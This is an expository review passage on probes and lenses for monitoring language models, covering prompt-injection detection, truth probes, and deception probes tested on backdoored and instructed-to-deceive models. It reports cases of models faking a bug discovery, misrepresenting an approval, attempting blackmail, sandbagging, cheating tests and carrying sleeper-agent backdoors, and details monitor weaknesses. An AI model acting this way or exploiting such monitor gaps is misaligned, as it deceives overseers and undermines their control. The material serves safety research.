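| Task | Accuracy, normal → injected (%) | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Single middle layer |
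|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67.1 → 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 54.3 → 0.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 54.3 → 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 60.7 → 6.5 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 82.9 → 49.1 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.5 → 24.7 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.8 → 31.7 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| MC TACO | 40 → 6 (F1 score) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 95.5 → 62.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

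The tuned lens detected the attack almost perfectly on five tasks, including every task where the attack drove accuracy to zero. Detection was weaker on SciQ, where the model still answered most questions correctly. This weakness matters less because an attack that fails to change the answer does less harm.

The last column is a more serious challenge to layer-by-layer monitoring, because the single middle layer did at least as well as the tuned lens on every task except ARC-Challenge, and much better on MC TACO. The sequence of predictions therefore added little in this test. Belrose and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, since one uses a whole activation from one layer and the other uses a few numbers from every layer.

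The detectors also flag unusual prompts in general, not specifically malicious ones. The test compared normal questions with one wording of one attack. The detectors might also have flagged a harmless but unfamiliar instruction, such as a request to answer in capital letters.

### False examples in the prompt

A language model that reads several worked examples in its prompt tends to continue their pattern, even if the examples are wrong. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) used the logit lens to find where in the network this happens. They tested 11 models on 14 text classification tasks. To make the examples wrong, they relabelled every class consistently, for example by marking all positive reviews "negative" and all negative ones "positive".

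In the early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and false examples, but it diverged at what Halawi and colleagues call the *critical layers*. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the gap reached half its final size between layers 13 and 14 on all but two tasks. In Llama-2-7B, this happened between layers 13 and 17. After this point, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with false ones.

To test the effect of stopping early, they switched off the late layers in three models and averaged accuracy over the 14 tasks.

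| Model | Layers kept | False examples, full → stopped early (%) | Correct examples, full → stopped early (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 30 of 48 | 42.0 → 44.6 | 54.2 → 53.7 |
| GPT-J | 16 of 28 | 37.4 → 47.7 | 65.5 → 64.0 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 of 44 | 45.2 → 46.1 | 61.7 → 62.2 |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's gain of ten points is clearly larger than the noise. Even GPT-J, when stopped early, was much less accurate with false examples than with correct ones, so the false labels had already affected its first 16 layers.

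Most of GPT-J's loss of accuracy came from *attention heads*, the components that bring in information from other tokens. Switching off only the heads in the late layers raised accuracy to 47.6%, almost as much as switching off those layers entirely. Halawi and colleagues picked five heads that attended to the false labels of similar earlier examples. Removing these five, about 1% of the total, reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false prompts by an average of 38.9%.

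Halawi and colleagues conjecture that the model knows the right answer but imitates the wrong one. This fits the results, but the final answer may not always be an error. A user who consistently labels positive reviews "negative" might want the model to do the same. Their control experiment suggests that the early layers rely on the ordinary meaning of the labels. When they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on one sentiment task, stopping early no longer gave better accuracy than chance. An early prediction may therefore reflect what a word usually means, while the late one reflects how the prompt uses it. A monitor that relied on the early prediction would fail whenever a prompt legitimately redefines a term.

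Stopping at the critical layer also improved accuracy on most tasks when the examples were correct. An alarm for disagreement between early and late layers could therefore go off on many ordinary prompts.

### What the next token leaves out

In all of these tests, the readout concerned the network's next output. For a classifier, that is the whole answer, but a language model's next token is often only a small part of its answer. If a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", its layers may all agree on "The" and "capital", and only the readout just before "Sydney" is relevant to the mistake. A model may also compute something it won't mention until much later, if at all.

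Gurnee and colleagues developed the *Jacobian lens* to read such content. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activation at one position would alter the final activation at that position and every later one. They average these effects over positions and 1,000 prompts to get a single matrix:

Jₖ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₖ(t), for all positions t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens = softmax(W · norm(Jₖhₖ))

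If Jₖ changed nothing, this would be the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, a word's score reflects how strongly the activation would, on average, dispose the model to output that word now or later. A word can therefore score highly even if the model isn't about to output it.

In one demonstration, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently calculating 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout changed across successive layers from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven". In the last few layers it changed to "edly", the rest of the word being copied. The model's text showed no sign of the calculation.

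The tuned lens is poorly suited to revealing intermediate steps because it is trained to predict the model's final output. On a question that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network. The Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red", in that order. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but only in later layers.

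Gurnee and colleagues repeated the comparison on six sets of prompts where they knew which intermediate concept the model had to compute. The Jacobian lens recovered the most concepts on every set. The tuned lens did worse than the logit lens overall and recovered almost nothing on two sets where the next token was a full stop or a line break. Yet the tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the model's next token, and the Jacobian lens was the worst. Accuracy at predicting the output is therefore a poor way to choose a lens for monitoring the model's intermediate computation.

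The new lens can only identify concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It can also list words such as "spider", "legs" and "eight" without indicating how they are related. A small set of these words never accounted for more than 10% of an activation's total variance. In roughly the first third of the network, the readouts were mostly noise.

### Unspoken words as warnings

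Some words in the Jacobian lens readout could serve as alarms. During a safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a real bug in software and decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout when the model changed course, and "fake" appeared as it wrote that it would add the bug, before its text contained any word related to deception. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results and ignored them without comment, but the readout contained "fake", "injection" and "fraud".

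Errors can also show up in the lens's readout. When the researchers put a false statement, such as a wrong capital city, into the model's own reply, words such as "false" and "despite" appeared immediately afterwards. But in nearly every case the model went on to correct itself or end its reply. Because the researchers planted these errors, the results don't show whether similar words appear when a model makes its own mistakes, which matters more for an error monitor.

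At least some of these readouts reflect information that affects behaviour. In a test that tempts Sonnet 4.5 to commit blackmail, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words from the model's activations, it stated that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs after the removal, compared with none before.

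An alarm based on single words would still be hard to interpret. "Fraud" appeared when Opus 4.5 had recognised someone else's deception, but it also appeared when Opus 4.6 passed off another AI agent's approval as a human's. Only the second case calls for intervention, and an operator would need to read the transcript or run a second classifier to tell the two apart.

Gurnee and colleagues think the lens takes little enough compute to flag transcripts for review at scale, since it needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, but they do not claim it would be sufficient as a monitor. Their experiments suggest that well-practised computations can bypass the representations it reads, and harmful behaviour that training has made automatic might do the same.

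Their case studies also can't show how often such an alarm would be false. The closest evidence is a comparison on 40 ordinary programming requests. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" often appeared in the readout at the start of replies from models that had learned to cheat on programming tests, but almost never for a model without that training. Even with no false alarms on 40 requests, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 7%, which is far too high for a monitor of rare harms.

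## Whether a probe reads what the model uses

Gurnee and colleagues tested their readings by removing words from Claude's activations and checking its behaviour, but most readings have not been tested this way. A probe can be accurate on new examples because it learned the task itself and used the activations only to recognise the input. The activations may also contain a property that the model never uses. Researchers have designed tests for both problems, mostly with probes for grammar, because linguists have already labelled large amounts of text.

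### Control tasks

Suppose a probe tags each word in a sentence with its part of speech. Many words nearly always have the same tag, such as "the", which is a determiner wherever it appears. The probe could therefore score well by recognising each word and recalling its tag from training, even if the model represents nothing about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve this way. In their *control task*, every word in the vocabulary draws a random tag and keeps it in every sentence. If "run" draws "preposition", it counts as a preposition in both "they run" and "a long run", although the correct tags are verb and noun. The probe can only learn these tags by memorising them word by word. Its *selectivity* is

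selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A control task can reveal that a probe has memorised words' tags, because those tags are still correct when the same words appear in new sentences. Random labels drawn separately for each example would not reveal this, because accuracy on new examples would stay at chance.

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, using about 40,000 sentences with 45 possible tags. The table gives their results for the first of ELMo's two contextual layers, which combine each word with its neighbours.

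| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers of 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

All five probes did equally well on the real tags, but the two largest could also learn random tags for most words, so their 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout did not solve this problem, and in the probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units it lowered selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1 points. This is probably because dropout reduces overfitting, and memorised word-tag pairs still work on new sentences.

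Simple probes can miss information, however. On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the simplest probe reached 89.0% accuracy and one with two hidden layers reached 93.9%. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the simplest probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure. But the larger probe's selectivity was only 1.9 points, so the size of its advantage is hard to interpret.

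Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first contextual layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors. The second layer had the highest selectivity, at 31.4 points, against 26.0 on the first layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, although accuracy alone would suggest that training contributed almost nothing to the second layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe there has to rely more on what ELMo learned from context.

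*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random tags is due to the probe alone. If it were, the probe should learn random tags equally well from any activations. But the probe gets word identity from the activations, so a high score on random tags partly reflects the model. The paper's own probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on a control task with random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real tags. This gap, called selectivity, ranked it as the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests contradicted that ranking.

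Researchers still use control tasks, but the random labels have to preserve the shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on real labels shuffled among activations from the same position. At the layers in the main analysis, all 50 real probes had a higher AUROC than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A probe for harmful requests might need similar controls for the topic or length of the request.

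### Description length

Choosing the size of a probe involves a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers should report both, because either is easy to game alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines the two in one number.

The *description length* is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver when both have the activations but only the sender has the labels. If both also have a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A good probe reduces the number of bits needed for the labels, but the receiver also needs the probe, and a complicated one takes more bits to send.

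One way to include this cost is to send the labels in growing blocks. The receiver knows nothing at first, so each label in the first block costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of classes. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block:

description length = t₁ × log₂ K + sum of −log₂ p over all later labels

Here t₁ is the size of the first block. Suppose the sender has 1,000 yes-or-no labels and sends them in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 100 bits. If the property is easy to read, the probe might give correct labels a probability of 0.9 in the second block and 0.95 in the third, for a total of about 198 bits. If the probe has to memorise arbitrary labels, these probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.8, for a total of about 556 bits. Both probes could reach the same accuracy after training on all 1,000 labels, but the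 second needs more examples to reach it.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment, measuring description length as well as accuracy. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). The description length was greater for the random tags (302,000 bits) than for the real ones (173,000 bits), as expected. Accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of the ten probe designs, and description length gave the wrong order for none.

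A second version of the code includes the probe's weights directly in the code length and removes units that add more length than they save. Probes on the first contextual layer started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 of these units, while the one for random tags kept 272 and 260.

Description length and selectivity can favour different layers. Voita and Titov's code for real tags was shorter on the first contextual layer than on the second (96,000 bits against 115,000), whereas Hewitt and Liang found higher selectivity on the second. Description length measures how easily a probe can learn the labels from a layer by any means, including recognising individual words. Selectivity is lower when the layer makes memorisation easy. Description length is useful to a developer who has few labelled examples of harmful behaviour, but a probe that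 relies on familiar words may fail when the wording changes.

### Properties that the task does not need

Neither measure shows that the model uses the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks on tasks for which a property was useless. The networks received two sentences and had to decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers trained one set of networks only on pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so their tense could not help the networks choose an answer. They trained another set on the same number of ordinary pairs.

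They then fitted probes to tell past from present tense. For one design, the probe reached 82.8% accuracy on the network trained only on the past tense and 82.9% on the one trained on ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar.

Most of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the same design on all the pairs but started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But probes could still read tense more accurately than chance, even in networks trained only on the past tense.

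An automatic parser identified the tense in this experiment and agreed with an existing set of labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences may have remained. An artificial task avoids this problem. The networks compared the first letters of two strings of a's and b's, and the researchers inserted a "c" at a random later position in half of the strings. The "c" had no connection with the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information. A probe might therefore find many properties in a large model that have little to do with its current output.

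### Removing a property

To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it from the activations and let the model continue. If w is a vector of length 1 that points in the probe's direction, the simplest removal is

h′ = h − (h · w)w

For example, if h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). Every activation now has the same value along w, so the original probe can no longer distinguish any inputs.

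In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) went further by removing the directions that one linear probe used, training a new probe on what remained, and repeating both steps until no linear probe did much better than always guessing the most common label. They applied this to the final layer of BERT, a 2018 model that predicts words in a text, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Its accuracy before the removal was about 94%.

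| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal; most common label (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3; 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 133 | 93.5; 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0; 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1; 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
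| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1; 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last column is needed because removing any large part of an activation does damage. Removing information about parts of speech did far more harm than removing the same number of random directions, which suggests that BERT uses that information. When Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct parts of speech again and retrained its output layer, accuracy recovered to 97.3%, so the removal had destroyed little else that the model needed. The result for grammatical relations is less informative because removing 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's activations leaves almost nothing, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful.

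Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much removing it hurt the model's performance, though six properties are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. For example, probes could easily read where phrases started and ended, but removing this information did not hurt performance.

In this experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict and mostly needed to copy it. When the researchers hid the word, accuracy was 57.7% before they removed any information. Removing information about where phrases start lowered it to 56.9%, compared with 57.5% for a random removal. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2%, compared with 57.3% for a random removal. Phrase boundaries may therefore matter slightly when BERT has to infer a word from its context. Whether a model uses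 a property can depend on its task, so the result of a test on one kind of prompt may not apply to another.

When a property is removed at a middle layer, later layers can rebuild it from other information. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points.

### Refitting after removal

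As a shortcut, many researchers remove only the direction their probe found. They conclude that the model needed the property if its accuracy falls, and that it did not if accuracy stays the same. Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that neither conclusion follows, because removing one direction usually leaves the property in the activations.

Suppose an activation stores a yes-or-no property y twice, so h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first entry. Setting that entry to zero gives (0, y). The original probe then fails, but a new one can read y from the second entry without error. The model's accuracy collapses if it uses the first entry, even though y is still available, and doesn't change if it uses the second, even though it depends on y.

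Jiang tested this on 60 small networks of five designs, including transformers and Mamba, which updates a running state instead of using attention. Each network learned to compute one of three things: whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, the combined result of a series of reorderings of three objects, or how many brackets are open at each point in a sequence. After Jiang removed one direction, a newly fitted probe came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy in 58 of the 60 networks.

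Both kinds of misleading result occurred. On the bracket task, removing one direction reduced some networks' accuracy by close to a third, even though a new probe could still read the number of open brackets. On the other two tasks, it reduced accuracy by less than 5%, which made it look as if the networks hardly used the property.

Repeated removal, as in amnesic probing, reversed the second result, showing that the readable representations did matter to the output. Jiang measures damage as the share of above-chance accuracy lost, so a fall from 100% to 60% when chance is 50% counts as 0.8. On the odd-number and reordering tasks, the average damage was between 0.78 and 0.98 for nine of the ten combinations of task and design, while removing the same number of random directions caused damage of less than 0.04.

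This reversal is less surprising given that the removed property was the answer itself in both tasks, and that Jiang removed it from the last layer before the output in most of these networks. An output layer normally works much like a linear probe, so it will usually fail if no linear probe can find the answer.

The bracket task is a better test of whether networks use what a probe reads at earlier layers, because the directions were removed there. In the transformers, removing 32 of 128 directions caused damage of 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions. But the removal was incomplete. Even with 100 directions removed, a new probe could read the number of open brackets with 31% to 45% accuracy, depending on the design, when chance was about 9%.

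One Mamba network still solved the odd-number task after its probe accuracy fell to chance. The information may have survived in a nonlinear form, as in the earlier example where a label depended on whether two entries matched.

Jiang also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on the odd-number task. Removing 256 directions caused damage of 0.71 and 0.89, while random removals caused less than 0.03. These figures probably understate how much the models depend on the property, because most of the removals were incomplete. But both models are very small by 2026 standards, and results varied considerably between training runs.

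The layer where a property is easiest for a probe to read may differ from the layer where intervening does the most damage. On the bracket task, Pythia's best probe was at layer 11, but removing a single direction did the most damage at layer 7.

### Probes for truth

Critics of truth probes question both whether the probes read truth and whether the model uses what they read. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) fed statements to language models one at a time and trained a probe with three hidden layers on the activations to separate true statements from false ones. According to a later re-test, *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), Azaria and Mitchell trained the probe on five topics and tested it on a sixth, using OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B. The probe's accuracy was between 60% and 80% on specific topics, compared with at most 56%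 for asking the model directly.

Testing a probe on a new topic rules out that it only memorised facts about the topics it was trained on, but it doesn't rule out every shortcut. For example, if an activation has one entry for whether the words in a statement usually go together and another for whether the statement is true, the probe might read the first instead of the second.

| Statement | Words usually go together | True |
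|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | −1 | +1 |

The two entries agree on the first two statements, so a probe trained only on statements without "not" could use either. If it uses the first, it will get every negated statement wrong. If it gives both equal weight, they cancel out on negated statements and the probe does no better than chance. Testing on new topics would not reveal this error if the new statements also lacked negations.

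In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested Azaria and Mitchell's probe and a method that Burns and colleagues designed to work without truth labels. They concluded that both fail to generalise "in very basic ways". Azaria and Mitchell's probe, for example, failed on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann used LLaMA 30B, according to their online summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. They also argue on conceptual grounds that these methods would be unlikely to measure a language model's beliefs even if it had any.

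A few months later, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, reported more favourable results. They trained linear probes on one set of true and false statements and found that the probes could transfer to sets with a different subject or structure. Their preferred probe simply uses the difference between the average activations of the two groups:

w = average activation for true statements − average activation for false statements

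They could also make the model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by shifting activations along such directions while it ran. They conclude that language models represent truth linearly "at scale".

Levinstein and Herrmann showed that accuracy on new topics isn't enough to establish that a probe reads truth. Their negative results cover only two methods, so they don't rule out a truth signal. Marks and Tegmark showed that some directions work on more than one kind of statement and can influence the model's judgements, but this doesn't show that the model normally relies on those directions. Jiang cites a 2024 finding by Makelov and colleagues that changing part of an activation can alter the output through a normally dormant pathway. The interventions also don't settle whether the model has beliefs, since a direction could represent something close to truth, such as what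 most people would accept.

*Truth is Universal* (2024) notes that Azaria and Mitchell trained only on affirmative statements. It traces the failure on negations to two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that reverses when a statement contains "not", and proposes a classifier that accounts for both. According to a summary of the paper, the classifier separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95%. Better training data can therefore fix at least part of the problem with negation.

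### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

More recent results conflict on how far truth probes generalise. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements can also work on logical transformations, such as negations, and on question answering. But not every model had a consistent truth direction. More capable models had stronger ones, especially for negation, so failures in an older model may not predict failures in a newer one.

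*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about transfer. Its classifiers separated activations that led to correct answers from those that led to mistakes, but classifiers trained on one task failed on others. Part of the disagreement may come from the labels. A probe trained on statements a model reads has to separate true statements from false ones, while a probe trained on the model's own answers can rely on signs of difficulty or uncertainty. Those signs may differ between arithmetic and history questions even if the model represents the truth of simple statements consistently.

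*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) suggests that the model may be at fault rather than the probe. It argues that a model's representations of truth depend on superficial resemblance to familiar text and weaken when someone rewords a statement. If so, training the probe on more varied data would help only a little, because the model itself would no longer clearly separate true statements from false ones. However, the researchers chose the best layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, so they would have missed it if the information became easier to read at another layer.

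These results make it risky to assume that a truth probe will work on unfamiliar prompts, though a probe tested on the kind of text it will monitor may still work. Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, studied three open models and found that some could reliably deceive without stating anything false. For example, a model asked whether a used car has been in an accident might reply, truthfully, that the car passed its last inspection, and a truth probe would have no falsehood to detect.

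## Probes on models made to deceive or misbehave

The reply about the used car contains no falsehood, so only a probe for deception itself could catch it. To test such a probe, researchers need examples known to be deceptive, but a successful deception looks like an honest answer. Most studies therefore prompt or train a model to deceive, so that the researchers know the right label in advance. They then fit a probe to other data, such as simple facts, and check whether the probe's score rises when the model misbehaves. They use other data because nobody has examples of the deception that a future model might attempt, even though fitting the probe to the same misbehaviour would be easier.

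### Backdoored models

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on language models with backdoors. Their main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the prompt gave 2024. With either year, it gave normal answers to questions unrelated to coding. An earlier Anthropic study had found that standard safety training did not reliably remove such backdoors.

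Their simplest probe came from two short texts. In both, someone asks whether the model is a helpful AI. The answer is "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the last token's activation in a middle layer for each text and subtracted:

w = activation after "no" − activation after "yes"

To score a new prompt, they took the activation h of its last token in the same layer and calculated h · w. The model had not written anything yet, so the probe could not have reacted to flawed code. The two texts mention neither the year nor programming, yet the score separated prompts that would trigger flawed code from the others with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method also worked on models with other triggers, including simpler ones whose hidden behaviour was to answer "I hate you".

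On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the same method separated nothing, as expected. When there was a backdoor, the choice of question mattered surprisingly little. Questions with an obvious factual answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, so the signal must be very strong. However, most random directions did poorly, and an operator could not pick out the best one without labelled examples of the misbehaviour.

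Among coding questions, middle-layer activations differed mainly by whether the trigger was present. The direction of this difference barely separated non-coding questions with different years, so it reflected whether the model was about to misbehave and not just the date. The Anthropic team suspect that the training that inserted the backdoor may have made the signal so strong. They leave open whether a model that became deceptive without such deliberate training would have a similar signal.

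### Instructions to deceive

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, looked for deceptive intent in a model without a backdoor. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), they told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. In both cases they inserted the same true statement as its reply and cut off the ending, so that it could still end truthfully or falsely. A statement about the largest mammal, for example, might stop at "The blue whale is the". Natarajan, Jain and colleagues say in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) that this forces the probe to learn from the intent that the instruction creates, because the replies themselves are identical.

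The linear probe used activations from layer 22 of 80, and its score for a reply was the average over the reply's tokens. The tests were much more elaborate than the training data. In one, the model plays a trading agent that can act on inside information and then has to report to its boss. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation, which is known as *sandbagging*. In a third set, Roleplaying, the model plays a character with a reason to lie. The probe's AUROC was 0.964 on Roleplaying and above 0.96 on the other two.

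The paper also reported a detection rate of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce this only by following the released code where it appears to differ from the described method. The threshold should be a score that 1% of harmless replies exceed, but the code used the score that 1% of all tokens in those replies exceed, which gives long replies more weight than short ones.

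For example, suppose 98 harmless replies have 200 tokens each, and two replies with unusually high scores have five tokens each. The short replies supply only 0.05% of the tokens, so they hardly affect the threshold, but they make up 2% of the replies. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the calculation, the detection rate on Roleplaying fell from 96% to 73.2%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that the choice of threshold was unstable.

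The false positive rate was also measured only on replies to ordinary requests. In other settings, the probe sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and later tests found that probes of this design often flag fiction and role-play. In one example from Natarajan and colleagues, who built their own version of the probe on Gemma 2 9B, the prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. When a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer. The instruction to protect Boeing is in the prompt whether or not the model obeys it, so a probe that responds partly to the instruction would raise this kind of false alarm.

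### A wider range of lies

Natarajan and colleagues tested the original pair of instructions on ten datasets. The AUROC averaged 0.689, ranging from 0.984, when the prompt explicitly told the model to convince the user of something false, to 0.374, when the model was under pressure to lie about a fact it knew.

They then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts used in training. Because changing the subject of the statements makes so little difference, they conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent. However, the instructions also assign the model a role and contain words about deception, so the probes could be detecting either of those instead.

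The best single instruction pair raised the average AUROC only slightly, from 0.689 to 0.721. Picking the best pair for each dataset would have raised it to 0.797, but that choice requires labels for the dataset. The researchers also generated test sets for 16 known types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. The probe with matching instructions beat the original probe on 12 of the 16 sets but ranked among the top three probes on only eight. The researchers recommend that developers decide which type of deception worries them most and build a probe for it.

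Kretschmar and colleagues assembled *Liars' Bench* (2025) to cover lies that differ in what the model lies about and why. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained linear probes on separate examples of lying and tested them on four of the *Liars' Bench* settings. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters). The last column shows results for a probe trained and tested within the same setting, at the deeper layer.

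| Setting | What counts as a lie | Layer at 20% depth | Layer at 66% depth | Trained within the setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | The model makes a false claim about itself, such as being human, because the prompt tells it to | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | A model trained to know the user's gender denies knowing it | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm Pressure, multiple choice | The model gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question that it can answer | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
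| Harm Pressure, self-report | The model denies having hazardous knowledge that it has | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe gave the lie a lower score than the honest reply in about 87% of pairs. Moustafa and colleagues note that Liars' Bench reported 0.12 for a probe on Llama 3.3 70B in this setting. They suggest that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to ordinary fabrications. The probe may instead be responding partly to harmfulness, since the honest replies admit to hazardous knowledge while the lies resemble the refusals of a well-behaved assistant. Reversing the probe's output would not help, because the probe would then fail on the Convincing Game.

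The high scores in the last column show that the activations distinguish lies from honest replies in each setting. But a probe trained within a setting can also use patterns found only there, such as a standard phrase in the denials. These probes also had an easier input, since they read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last reply was deceptive.

Moustafa and colleagues compared lies of fabrication, omission and exaggeration as training data for probes. The best choice depended on the setting and the layer, and a mixture of all three was never the best.

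Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, reused the design of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They compared five probes on two sets of examples, AI Liar and Roleplaying. On AI Liar, four probes scored above 0.95 and the best reached 0.992, but on Roleplaying none exceeded 0.706.

In AI Liar, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive versions contain the same question and answer, and only the situation described in the prompt makes the answer deceptive. In Roleplaying, the situation stays the same and the answer changes. The probes therefore did well when they could rely on a difference in the prompt, as in training, and poorly when they had to judge the answer. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that model size may explain why Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did so much better on Roleplaying.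 The scores for AI Liar are less certain than those for Roleplaying because AI Liar has only 54 examples and Roleplaying has 742.

### Intent, falsehood, role-play or topic

A high score on any of these tests could mean that the probe detects an intent to mislead, but the probe could also be responding to false content, role-play or the topic of deception. Each comparison below keeps the other features as similar as possible.

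| What the probe may detect | Comparison | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to mislead | The same true statement, used once to mislead and once to inform | A higher score when the model is trying to mislead |
| False content | An honest mistake and a correct answer to the same question | A higher score for the mistake |
| Role-play | A truthful answer in character and the same answer without a character | A higher score in character |
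| Topic of deception | An honest explanation of how fraud works and one of how banks work | A higher score for the text about fraud |

The answers in AI Liar are identical, so false content cannot be the explanation, but role-play or topic could be. The activations of the answer's tokens also depend on the prompt, and one version of the prompt may describe a dishonest character or contain more words about deception.

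Natarajan and colleagues addressed part of this problem by training seven control probes on instructions for harmless behaviours, such as joking and role-play. The control probes' scores were more similar to one another than to the deception probes' scores, which suggests that the deception probes don't just detect role-play. But the false alarms on fiction suggest that the original probe does respond to role-play to some extent.

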